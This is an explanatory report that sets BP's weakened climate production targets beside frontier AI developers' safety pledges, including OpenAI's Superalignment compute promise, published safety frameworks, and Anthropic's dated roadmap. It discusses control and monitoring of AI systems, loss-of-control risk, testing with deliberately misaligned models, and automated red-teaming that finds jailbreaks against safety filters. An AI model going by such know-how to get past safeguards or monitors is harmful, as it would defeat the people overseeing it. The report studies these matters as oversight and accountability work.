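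A paper for Britain's actuarial profession, *International practices in climate transition plan reporting* (2025), examined which of 150 large companies publish credible plans. Of these, 72 are banks, insurers and asset managers, and 78 are in industries such as mining, oil and food. The authors gave each company 2 points for a credible plan, 1 for a plan that was not credible and 0 for no published plan. They counted a plan as credible if it followed the TPT's framework or a similar one from GFANZ, the alliance of financial firms. They then tested which company characteristics were associated with higher scores.

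Location made the most difference to whether companies published credible plans. Those based in the UK or the EU were significantly more likely to do so, even after allowing for size, profitability and other differences. Good CDP scores also went with better results among financial firms, but not among industrial firms. Mining companies had the highest publication rate of the industrial firms, at 63%. Of 14 large pension funds reviewed separately, five had published a plan, and these plans were generally poor.

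The location result is weak evidence that regulation works. The paper compares companies at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether any improved after a rule changed. UK and EU companies also face different investors, customers and politicians from companies elsewhere, and only 16 of the 150 companies were British. Some of the figures for financial firms are slightly inconsistent. The paper counts 25 plans among the 72 firms, or 35%, but the highest rate it gives for any of the three financial sectors is 32%, for asset managers. Because it measures credibility by what a plan contains, the paper also cannot show whether any company kept to its plan.

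### Does compulsory disclosure cut emissions?

CDP and the consultancy Bain found that companies with transition plans cut their emissions by 8.3% a year, compared with 3.9% for companies without one, according to WWF-UK. If both groups started with the same emissions and kept to these rates for ten years, the companies with plans would end up emitting about 37% less than the others.

When a company with a transition plan cuts its emissions, the plan may not be the cause. A company that volunteers to write one may already want to cut emissions, or may be in an industry where that is cheap. For example, an electricity company about to close its last coal plant has good reason to publish a plan, but its emissions would have dropped anyway.

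A legal mandate helps separate these explanations because it forces reluctant companies to disclose as well. Researchers compare companies that a new rule covers with similar ones that it does not, before and after the rule begins. If the covered companies cut emissions by 20% and the others by 12%, the estimated effect of the rule is 8 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if emissions in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without the rule.

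WWF-UK summarises three studies that used comparisons of this kind. A 2013 rule made listed companies incorporated in the UK report their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The rule cut their emissions by between 8% and 16% over a ten-year window. In the United States, power plants that had to report under a federal programme lowered their rate of carbon dioxide emissions by 7% over a 14-year window. In France, institutional investors that had to report on their climate exposure and policies reduced their financing of fossil fuel companies by around 40% compared with a control group.

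This is the best available evidence that disclosure can change what companies do, because willingness to disclose cannot explain the results. But listed British companies may have faced growing pressure from investors during the same years, and researchers could mistake the effect of that pressure for that of the rule. An American company could also lower the emissions rate at its reporting plants by moving dirtier production to plants that don't have to report.

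A bigger problem with applying these results to transition plans is that the British and American rules made companies publish their past emissions, a figure that is hard to evade and has to be reported every year. A plan contains promises about the future, which the company writes and can rewrite. No study in WWF-UK's list tests the effect of requiring companies to publish plans. The emissions effects in the British and American studies are also much smaller than the 37% gap between volunteers and other companies. The studies measure different things, but much of that gap probably reflects the kind of company that volunteers.

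WWF-UK also gives an example about safety. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American law, required mining companies to report accidents and safety citations in their annual reports, and researchers found that worker safety in those companies' mines improved. Here too, the companies had to publish past events that could be counted.

### BP's promise to produce less oil and gas

On 4 August 2020, the oil company BP announced that its production would fall by 40% within ten years. It expected to produce around 1.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2030, down from 2.6 million in 2019, according to the copy of the announcement it filed with the American securities regulator (*Form 6-K*, 2020). This unit counts gas by its energy content. BP also promised not to explore for oil in new countries, and to raise its yearly low-carbon investment tenfold to around $5 billion.

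BP's promise to shrink its main business was unusual for an oil company, and it had a metric, a base year and a deadline. But BP wrote that production was "expected to" fall, which is weaker than the "aims" it used for emissions. The announcement gave no production figure for any year between 2019 and 2030, so BP had no interim milestone to meet. It also did not name an oil price at which BP would reconsider, although BP had based its financial forecasts on $50 to $60 a barrel.

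BP weakened the promise on 7 February 2023. It now aimed to produce around 2.0 million barrels a day in 2030, about 25% less than in 2019 (BP, 2023). It had also promised to cut emissions from the carbon in the oil and gas it produced by 35–40% by 2030, and it lowered that goal to 20–30%. Russia had invaded Ukraine a year earlier, and the disruption to supplies had raised prices and brought BP record profits (Mathis, 2023). Bernard Looney, the chief executive, argued that the world needed secure and affordable energy as well as cleaner energy. BP also said that its oil and gas fields had become more reliable and more profitable, so it would keep some of them for longer.

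BP was fairly honest in printing the old and new figures together and giving reasons for the revision, but less candid in how it presented them. The figures came well down the press release, under the heading "Leaning further into bp's strategy". The summary at the top mentioned only that BP would invest up to $8 billion more in oil and gas by 2030, and up to the same amount more in its greener businesses.

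BP abandoned its planned production cut altogether on 26 February 2025. BP's *Growing shareholder value* (2025) announced that production would grow to 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030. BP raised oil and gas investment to about $10 billion a year and cut planned investment in the energy transition by more than $5 billion a year. The release did not mention the earlier figures of 40% and 25%. BP wrote that it had retired all its previous aims and targets, including, according to a footnote, everything it had first announced on 4 August 2020.

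| Announcement | Planned production in 2030 (million barrels a day) | Change from 2019 | Reasons BP gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | About 1.5 | Down 40% | Energy markets were shifting towards low carbon |
| February 2023 | About 2.0 | Down about 25% | Energy security and affordability; better-performing oil and gas fields |
| February 2025 | 2.3 to 2.5 | Down 4% to 12% | Cash flow, returns and changes in energy markets |

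BP gave the percentages for 2020 and 2023. The last one is calculated from its 2019 figure of 2.6 million barrels, assuming BP counted production the same way throughout.

This assumption matters because the size of a cut can depend heavily on what is counted. BP's 2019 figure left out its share of production by Rosneft, a Russian oil company in which it held a large stake. After the invasion, BP stopped reporting Russian production. BP pointed out in 2023 that its reported production for 2022 was therefore about 40% lower than the total it had reported for 2019, which included Rosneft. By that measure, it had made its 40% cut eight years early, although no oil field had closed as a result. To its credit, BP did not claim this as a success. The original plan also relied on "active portfolio management", which largely means buying and selling fields, so part of the cut might have been what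 the TPT called "paper decarbonisation".

BP's decisions can be defended, because a plan should be able to change in response to events, and a major war in Europe is a good reason to reconsider energy supplies. But in 2025 BP talked mainly about cash flow and shareholder returns, which it could have weighed in 2020. It had presented the original strategy to investors as profitable.

Investors did not obviously punish BP for the change, and some had been pushing for it. Elliott Management, a hedge fund, took a stake of about 5% in February 2025 and pressed the company to concentrate on oil and gas, according to City AM's *BP suffers shareholder revolt over climate U-turn at crunch AGM*. By April 2026 BP's shares had risen by nearly 60% in a year, but the war in Iran had raised oil prices, so the rise does not clearly show what investors thought of the new strategy.

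At BP's annual meeting on 23 April 2026, more than 18% of votes went against the election of the new chair, Albert Manifold. The investment manager Legal & General, one of BP's largest shareholders, had said it was "deeply concerned" about the company's retreat on climate. The board also asked shareholders to cancel two resolutions from earlier meetings that oblige BP to publish certain climate information. According to Boursorama's *Stratégie climat*, the board argued that changes in the law had made the resolutions out of date. The proposal needed 75% of the vote and got about 47%.

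Shareholders may not have been voting about the climate. Wilson (2026), in *BP's AGM votes*, sees the vote against Manifold as a protest about the board's handling of a different resolution, not a rejection of BP's strategy. The activist shareholder group Follow This and several institutional investors had asked BP to set out its strategy for a world with falling demand for oil and gas. BP refused to put the resolution to a vote, saying it was legally invalid, and did not publicly explain the defect. BP removed Manifold a month later but gave little detail on why, according to The Irish Times' *BP investors push for change at 'mismanaged kingdom'* (2026), so his removal is not evidence about climate policy either.

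### What makes a plan binding

BP's board could drop the production cut by itself, but it needed three-quarters of shareholder votes to drop the disclosure resolutions. That requirement probably mattered more than the wording of either commitment. A company that wants others to believe its plan could limit its own power to change it, for example by agreeing to put any weakening of a target to a shareholder vote. Few boards would like this, and shareholders might well approve the change, but they would at least have to discuss it in public.

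Companies can also hold managers to a plan by tying their pay to it. When BP reset its strategy in 2025, it named four main targets, all financial, for cash flow, debt, costs and returns, and planned to use them in setting pay until 2027. If a company leaves its climate targets out of its pay scheme, its managers can reasonably guess that those targets matter less.

Companies also find it easier to keep promises that cost them little. By early 2025 BP had cut emissions from its own operations by about 38% since 2019, far more than its 2025 target of 20% and more than the 30% to 35% it had promised in 2020 to reach by 2030. After the reset, BP kept a 2030 target for these emissions but loosened it from 50% to a range of 45% to 50%, Argus Media reported. Cutting leaks and wasted energy can save an oil company money, while producing less oil costs it sales. A carbon price would narrow this difference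 by making companies pay for the emissions they failed to cut. Stefan Reichelstein, an emeritus professor of accounting at Stanford, told Columbia News Service that such a cost should give companies enough incentive to meet their targets.

Where missing a target has no consequences, a plan should at least ensure that the company has to publish its result. Lu and colleagues suggest that companies announce their emissions on a fixed date, as they do with their profits, so that journalists and investors know when to look. They also want outside organisations to track targets that disappear. IFRS S2's rule on explaining revisions should also help where regulators enforce it. These measures would have exposed many of the 320 missing results, and the evidence from emissions reporting suggests that some companies would have made larger cuts as a result. The measures would not have stopped BP from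 making its two changes, which it announced openly.

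## What do frontier AI developers now say about their future safety work?

BP's critics could show exactly how far it had retreated because it had published a figure and a year. By late 2026, AI developers were publishing a good deal about how they test and protect their current models and what they would do if a model turned out to be dangerous, but they rarely gave figures or dates for future safety work. Anthropic's roadmap has some dates, and OpenAI set a very ambitious one in 2023. Since then, OpenAI's most prominent dates have been for making its systems more capable.

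### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

The earliest prominent safety research goal with a date is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). The company set out to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system much smarter than people. The company's training methods relied on people to judge an AI system's work, which they could not do reliably if the system was much smarter than they were.

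OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on the rest of the alignment problem. First it needed a training method in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. It would then check the resulting model by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for problems in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI gave no dates for these steps but said it planned to share more of its roadmap later.

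OpenAI did give the goal a rough metric. It wrote in a footnote that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This at least meant that OpenAI would not be judging its own success, but it did not say who would speak for that community or what would happen if the experts disagreed.

OpenAI also promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the computing power that AI developers use to train and run models. The Transition Plan Taskforce wanted companies to give this kind of detail about resources.

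The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They told him that the team's compute never came close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. All spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their shares in the company, but Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

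It is hard to say whether OpenAI had broken its promise by then, because one of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of compute by July 2023, the pledge could have meant 200 units every year, 50 units a year for four years, or only 10 or 20 units a year at first, with most of the 200 coming in the fourth year. After ten months, the team would have been due about 167 units on the first reading, 42 on the second and as few as 8 on the third. A team that got very little could therefore show a clear breach on the first reading but perhaps none on the third.

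The wording left OpenAI other ways to provide less compute than the pledge seemed to promise. OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted chips that other teams used. The pledge also covered only compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute grew fivefold after that, 20% of the old amount would be 4% of the new one. The announcement didn't give the starting amount or any yearly figure. If OpenAI had published a yearly allocation and reported against it, outsiders could have spotted a shortfall without relying on anonymous former staff.

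The four-year deadline has not passed, but OpenAI does not appear close to meeting it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities. The post does not mention the 2023 goal. IFRS S2's rule on earlier plans is meant to prevent this kind of omission.

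### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, the month OpenAI disbanded the team, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. It was a modest promise, and anyone could check whether a company had kept it. Four more companies joined later.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, first proposed this kind of policy in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025. By that count, at least eight of the 20 signatories had published nothing that qualified ten months after the deadline. The count does not show how many of the twelve met the deadline. Not all of them published because of the promise, since Anthropic's framework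 is older than the summit.

By METR's reading, three of the twelve frameworks, those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, had no capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would become dangerous enough to need new protections. As in CDP's figures on climate plans, more companies have a document than have a useful one.

### Present practice and conditional promises

METR lists nine elements that many of the frameworks share, and a schedule for future safety research is not among them. Some elements describe what developers do now, such as how often they test models and who oversees the work. Others describe what developers would do in certain circumstances. Nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development.

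Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. The levels cover areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company warned that its adoption of these protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A climate transition plan would list this as a dependency, and a large one, because one rival that failed to adopt similar protections might be enough to release Google DeepMind from its commitment.

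Meta made a firmer commitment, saying "we will stop development" if one of its models reaches the critical threshold and it cannot reduce the risk. But Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a natural reading, a dangerous ability might not count if people could already get it from a competitor's model.

Microsoft rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, and defines these levels in words because it wants flexibility while the science is young. xAI, which makes the Grok models, relies much more on numerical benchmarks, which should be easier for outsiders to check. However, xAI described them as thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize", so it did not commit to using them. METR found that all four companies had conditions for halting a release, and all but xAI had conditions for halting development. These were the frameworks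 as of December 2025, and all four companies expected to update them.

OpenAI's conditional promises have been tested. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to release a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, it also required safeguards during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical capabilities in cyberattacks, so it moved work on the model to more secure systems. According to OpenAI, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, fell by a further 59.2% in the following week.

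OpenAI found that its other models' use of the chips soon rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. This looks a little like "paper decarbonisation", because total activity hardly changed, although work on less capable models may well be safer. OpenAI published these figures voluntarily, but they show that a promise to pause one model is much narrower than a promise to slow down.

Some of OpenAI's conditions have no end date. In August 2026, OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them to systems that met its new security standard. A deadline might have done harm by pressing staff to restart the work before the systems were ready. Shorter time limits can still be useful. Under the new rules, if staff don't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, OpenAI halts the process that triggered it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI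 Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### Dates for capability

OpenAI has been much more willing to set dates for its capability goals. In a livestream in October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said "we may totally fail at this goal", but thought it was in the public interest to be open about it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

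On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its first goal, an AI research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system planned for 2028 would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

The announcement reads much like a progress report on a transition plan. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agent effort for every working day by a person. It also reported a less flattering figure: more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. That fits a system that works "under human direction", but the definition is generous. OpenAI also used an AI system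 to judge whether the tasks had succeeded, so outsiders have to take the result largely on trust.

In 2023 OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher and set a deadline for solving alignment. Its current deadline is for building an automated AI researcher, which it says could also work on safety. The safety part of the plan is now a conditional promise to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, including by slowing or stopping the development of systems OpenAI cannot sufficiently safeguard.

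A good argument for this arrangement is that nobody can schedule a scientific breakthrough, and a firm condition should override any date. The 2028 goal would have to wait if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI has shown some willingness to wait. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the condition gives outsiders no early warning if the safety work falls behind. In mid-2027, they may be able to judge whether the automated researcher is on schedule, but they will have no published schedule for the safety work it depends on.

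OpenAI also wants the law to require developers to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement. These reports could show how fast the danger was approaching, but the public would need a second report, on safeguards, to know whether developers were preparing fast enough.

### Safety cases and proposed limits

Three weeks later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*: "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings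 behaviour that is hard to predict. It therefore wanted to require documentation immediately that fell short of a full safety case.

ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported that several senior managers would review each safety case and that each should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This would give safety a kind of support that BP's climate goals lacked, though all the reviewers work for OpenAI.

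By 18 November, OpenAI had put at least part of its proposal into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and another before public release. OpenAI is unlikely to have reached the standards of nuclear power in only seven weeks. A dated list of what its safety cases must eventually contain would let readers see how much progress it had made.

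On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before building a model beyond each successive threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. The proposal built on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

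OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI also decided to publish its own perplexity figures over time, despite their commercial sensitivity, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

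A precondition tied to a number would be much easier to check than a promise to "sufficiently minimise" risk. But perplexity measures what a model can do, and a developer could report it accurately while its safeguards fell behind. The industry would need a second measure for the safeguards, which would probably be harder to agree on. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

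The proposal also depends on other companies. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI said pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September had come at a "real competitive cost". A developer that expects to relax its preconditions if rivals pull ahead should list its rivals' progress as a dependency.

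### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. The framework must describe the developer's approach to matters such as cybersecurity, internal governance, and the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Everything the law lists concerns how the developer works now or would respond to a danger, and the law does not require research goals with dates.

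OpenAI issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The document sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers and explains how the company tests for them. All its deadlines are for reviewing or publishing documents. OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, assess the framework at least once every 12 months, and publish important changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

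OpenAI is frank in the framework about its unfinished work. It describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory, as are most of its tiers for loss of control (the risk that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down). It also says it will continue to research nuclear and radiological threats. Any of this work could become a dated milestone, such as "publish tested tiers for loss of control by June 2027". The current framework doesn't indicate whether OpenAI expects to finish the work in months or years.

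SB 53 may even discourage such dates. It requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so a developer that missed a research deadline in the framework might break the law. A cautious lawyer would advise publishing the deadline elsewhere or not at all. OpenAI already keeps its Preparedness Framework as a separate document that includes practices beyond current legal requirements. The UK government faces a similar problem with its proposed duty to implement climate plans, since companies that must carry out their plans have a reason to promise less.

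New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach as California's law. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious safety incidents to the state. These duties cover existing protections and past incidents, so a developer could meet them without setting any goals for next year's research.

The EU Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to plan further ahead. They must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and describe the protections they would need at each tier. They must also estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier their models have reached, and give the assumptions behind the estimate.

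This is the closest any of the three comes to requiring a date, but it only forecasts when models will become dangerous and doesn't commit anyone to finish the protections by then. The forecast would still be very useful. If a developer expected its models to reach the top tier for cyberattacks in early 2027, readers would know roughly when the matching safeguards had to be ready and could ask how far along they were.

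The public may never see these estimates. Signatories send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as that summary, and it contains no forecast of when the company's models will reach a higher tier.

### How the documents compare with a transition plan

The table below shows whether the developers' documents include six things that a good transition plan contains. The last four rows mainly cover the common elements METR compared in December 2025. "None recorded" means the item is not among those elements, so a company may have published one elsewhere or more recently.

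| Document | Target | Metric | Date | Milestone | Dependency | Progress report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment pledge | Solve the core problems of alignment | Convincing the expert community | July 2027 | Steps without dates | New scientific breakthroughs | Only a plan to share more of its roadmap |
| OpenAI, automated AI researcher (a capability goal) | Build the system | OpenAI's own measurements | March 2028 | Research intern by September 2026 | Ability to preserve human control | Published in September 2026 |
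| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Keep risks acceptable | Tiers of capability | Review cycles only | None | None | Model reports and a log of changes |
| Google DeepMind, safety framework | Conditional | Critical capability levels | None recorded | None recorded | Similar measures by other developers | None recorded |
| Meta, safety framework | Conditional | How far a model enables set threat scenarios | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |
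| Microsoft, safety framework | Conditional | Four risk levels, described in words | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |
| xAI, safety framework | Conditional | Numerical benchmarks | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |

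## How has Anthropic's dated safety roadmap fared?

Anthropic first published its roadmap in February 2026. By 19 October, seven of its dated goals had ended. Anthropic reported that it had met four and "broadly achieved" two more. It retired the seventh, on alignment, without setting a new date. Anthropic judged every result itself, and outsiders can check only some of them.

### What the policy requires

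Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, introduced the requirement to keep a roadmap. Anthropic must maintain a list of "ambitious but achievable" safety goals, report whether it achieves them, and set new ones when it does. It can black out sensitive details in the public version, but the full text is available to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of investors that helps choose the board.

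Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will openly grade its progress toward them. It can change them, but says it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it does this, because if Anthropic postpones a goal to prioritize another project, they can't know whether it would have met the original date.

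Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without rewording its section on the roadmap. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, also requires the company to discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals in its Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and come out every three to six months. IFRS S2 similarly requires companies to report on plans they disclosed in earlier years.

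The revisions did change the definition of an event that serves as a second deadline. Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its roadmap goals by the time its AI systems can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. In Version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In Version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Steady progress does not meet the speed criterion, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. The new definition may be sensible, but a company can give itself more time by redefining the event that serves as its deadline.

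Anthropic publishes its goals partly as a "forcing function" on its own departments and partly in the hope that other developers will in turn publish goals it can learn from. There is little sign of this so far in other developers' published documents.

The idea of a forcing function draws on Anthropic's experience with earlier versions of the policy, which it credits with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic intended those versions to make important safeguards a requirement for launching new models, so a safety team that fell behind could delay a product. Missing a roadmap goal doesn't delay any product. Embarrassment may be enough to keep staff on schedule, but the earlier success doesn't show that it is.

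### The record so far

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes on the roadmap page, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the earlier wording of goals the company has finished, changed or dropped. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed six of the original goals with their deadlines, and those deadlines match the original ones Anthropic now gives.

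The table covers all the roadmap's dated goals, with their status on 24 November 2026.

| Goal | First date | Revised date | Reported outcome | Evidence an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch security research projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Met; two projects begun by 2 April | Short descriptions of the projects |
| Write a report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Met on 29 March; follow-up goal declined on 5 May | Log entries only; the report is internal |
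| Security project: working under extreme security, first phase | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved"; physical security work put aside | Anthropic's summary |
| Security project: verifying model outputs, prototype | 30 September 2026 | None | Broadly achieved; project renamed | Anthropic's summary |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Met, according to a log entry of 8 July | The published framework |
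| Uphold Claude's constitution (alignment) | 1 October 2026 | None; wording changed on 10 July | Retired on 19 October | The constitution, system cards and Risk Reports |
| Build world-class internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Met on 6 October 2026; 23 of 24 comparisons won, one tied | Summary figures; Anthropic plans a fuller account |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Pending | None yet |
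| Monitor internal AI development closely | 1 January 2027 | None | Pending | None yet |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | None; two areas added on 19 October | Pending | None yet |
| Propose policy on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Pending | The proposal, once published |
| Propose policy on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | None | Pending | A proposal, or an explanation of why there is none |

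The two goals due on 1 April were fairly easy. Anthropic set them less than six weeks earlier and was "highly confident" about both. One was to start one to three security research projects, and the other was to write the internal report on data retention, meaning how long the company keeps customers' data. In its summary of the data retention goal, Anthropic promised to set new roadmap goals based on the report, but in the details it left itself the option of announcing that it would set none.

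On 5 May, Anthropic announced that it would not set a new goal. It had begun a major project on data retention for some future models, and it thought other internal processes would keep that work moving without a public deadline. That may well be true, but outsiders now have no date on which to ask whether the project is finished.

Anthropic aimed to publish ambitious proposals for policymakers on managing the risks of AI across the industry, with stricter rules as the risks grow. It considers its Advanced AI Framework to meet this goal. It logged the result on 8 July, a week after the deadline, but did not state when the framework came out. Still, anyone can read the framework and decide how ambitious it is, so this result is easier to judge than most of the others.

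### The two security projects

Anthropic has postponed only one deadline so far. It belongs to one of the two security projects, which explores how Anthropic's staff would work under extreme security. On 2 April Anthropic set a deadline of 15 May for listing what it would need and making a first estimate of costs and timelines. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September, which increased the time allowed from about six weeks to six months.

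Anthropic said it had shifted resources to its broader goal of improving security across the company, where it expected larger safety benefits. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks, which are part of the design, would be feasible within one or two years. Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic gave them before the deadline passed.

On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the "substantive components" of the project. It had made the list, built prototype working environments to test how much they would slow staff down, and begun using some of the controls. But it had put aside the matching physical security measures "in favor of other work", although they had been in the project's description since February. The deadline covered only the list and the estimates. Anthropic therefore did more than it had promised by that date but less than it had described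 for the whole project, which an outsider could not tell from the words "broadly achieved" alone.

The other project was to build a prototype that can verify that an output came from a particular model, which would help reveal whether an attacker had tampered with the model. Anthropic also reported success on this project, and said the work had already found one rare and harmless fault. It renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it now thinks several approaches could give enough assurance. The change may be good engineering, but outsiders can't tell whether the prototype offers the kind of proof Anthropic described in April.

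### The red-teaming result

Anthropic already pays outsiders through a "bug bounty" programme to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to help with something its safeguards should block. In February it set out to develop an internal method of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants together. It was only moderately confident of success because this was a research problem.

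Anthropic compared an automated system with participants in its bounties between 20 April and 11 September. It made 24 comparisons, using eight questions on each of three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

The 24 comparisons are not independent, because the same eight questions are used repeatedly. But the result would be impressive even counting only the eight questions, since a system equal to the best human entrants would come out ahead on all eight about once in 256 attempts.

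The goal Anthropic set in February covered filters for both chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological weapons. Beating the best entry on each question also doesn't show that the system found as many different weaknesses as the participants did together. Anthropic judged that its own findings were more substantial overall, which was the test it had set, and it plans to publish a more detailed account. Outsiders can assess that judgement if the account includes the scores for each question and the scoring method.

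### The retired alignment goal

The alignment goal was to make sure Anthropic trains Claude in line with its constitution, which describes the character and principles the company wants the model to have. The goal had several parts, and the results were mixed.

Anthropic reported that it had kept the public constitution up to date. It now measures how well its models follow the constitution as part of its alignment assessments, which look for harmful patterns in a model's behaviour. All its recent system cards also include evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

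Anthropic had also promised to thoroughly test the arguments it uses to show that its models are safe. One way to do this is with deliberately misaligned models, as OpenAI had planned in 2023. Anthropic did some of this work and published the findings, but "not as extensively as we had intended". In February it had high confidence in the parts of the assessments that did not involve interpretability, including this testing, and only moderate confidence in the rest, so the shortfall it admitted was in the part it had expected to be easier.

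The remaining part was to check a sample of training data for serious conflicts with the constitution. Anthropic ran this check at first, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. A recent rerun also found nothing. Stopping makes sense if the data is clean, but the check may instead be poor at detecting conflicts. Anthropic's brief account doesn't show which is true.

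Anthropic published these results on 19 October, 18 days after the deadline. It then retired the goal while it considers which goals are most useful for alignment. It kept the promise to update the public constitution, but alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal. The monitoring goal due in January partly overlaps with alignment, because it includes using AI to look for worrying behaviour by Anthropic's own AI systems.

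Anthropic still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits consistently by the time AI can automate research, possibly in early 2027. Without a date or a new goal, readers cannot track its progress towards that point.

### The goals still to come

Three of the five remaining goals date from February and concern misuse, internal monitoring and security. Anthropic added two areas to the security goal in October, as it expanded its own data centres, but kept the July 2027 deadline. This makes the goal more ambitious, at least on paper.

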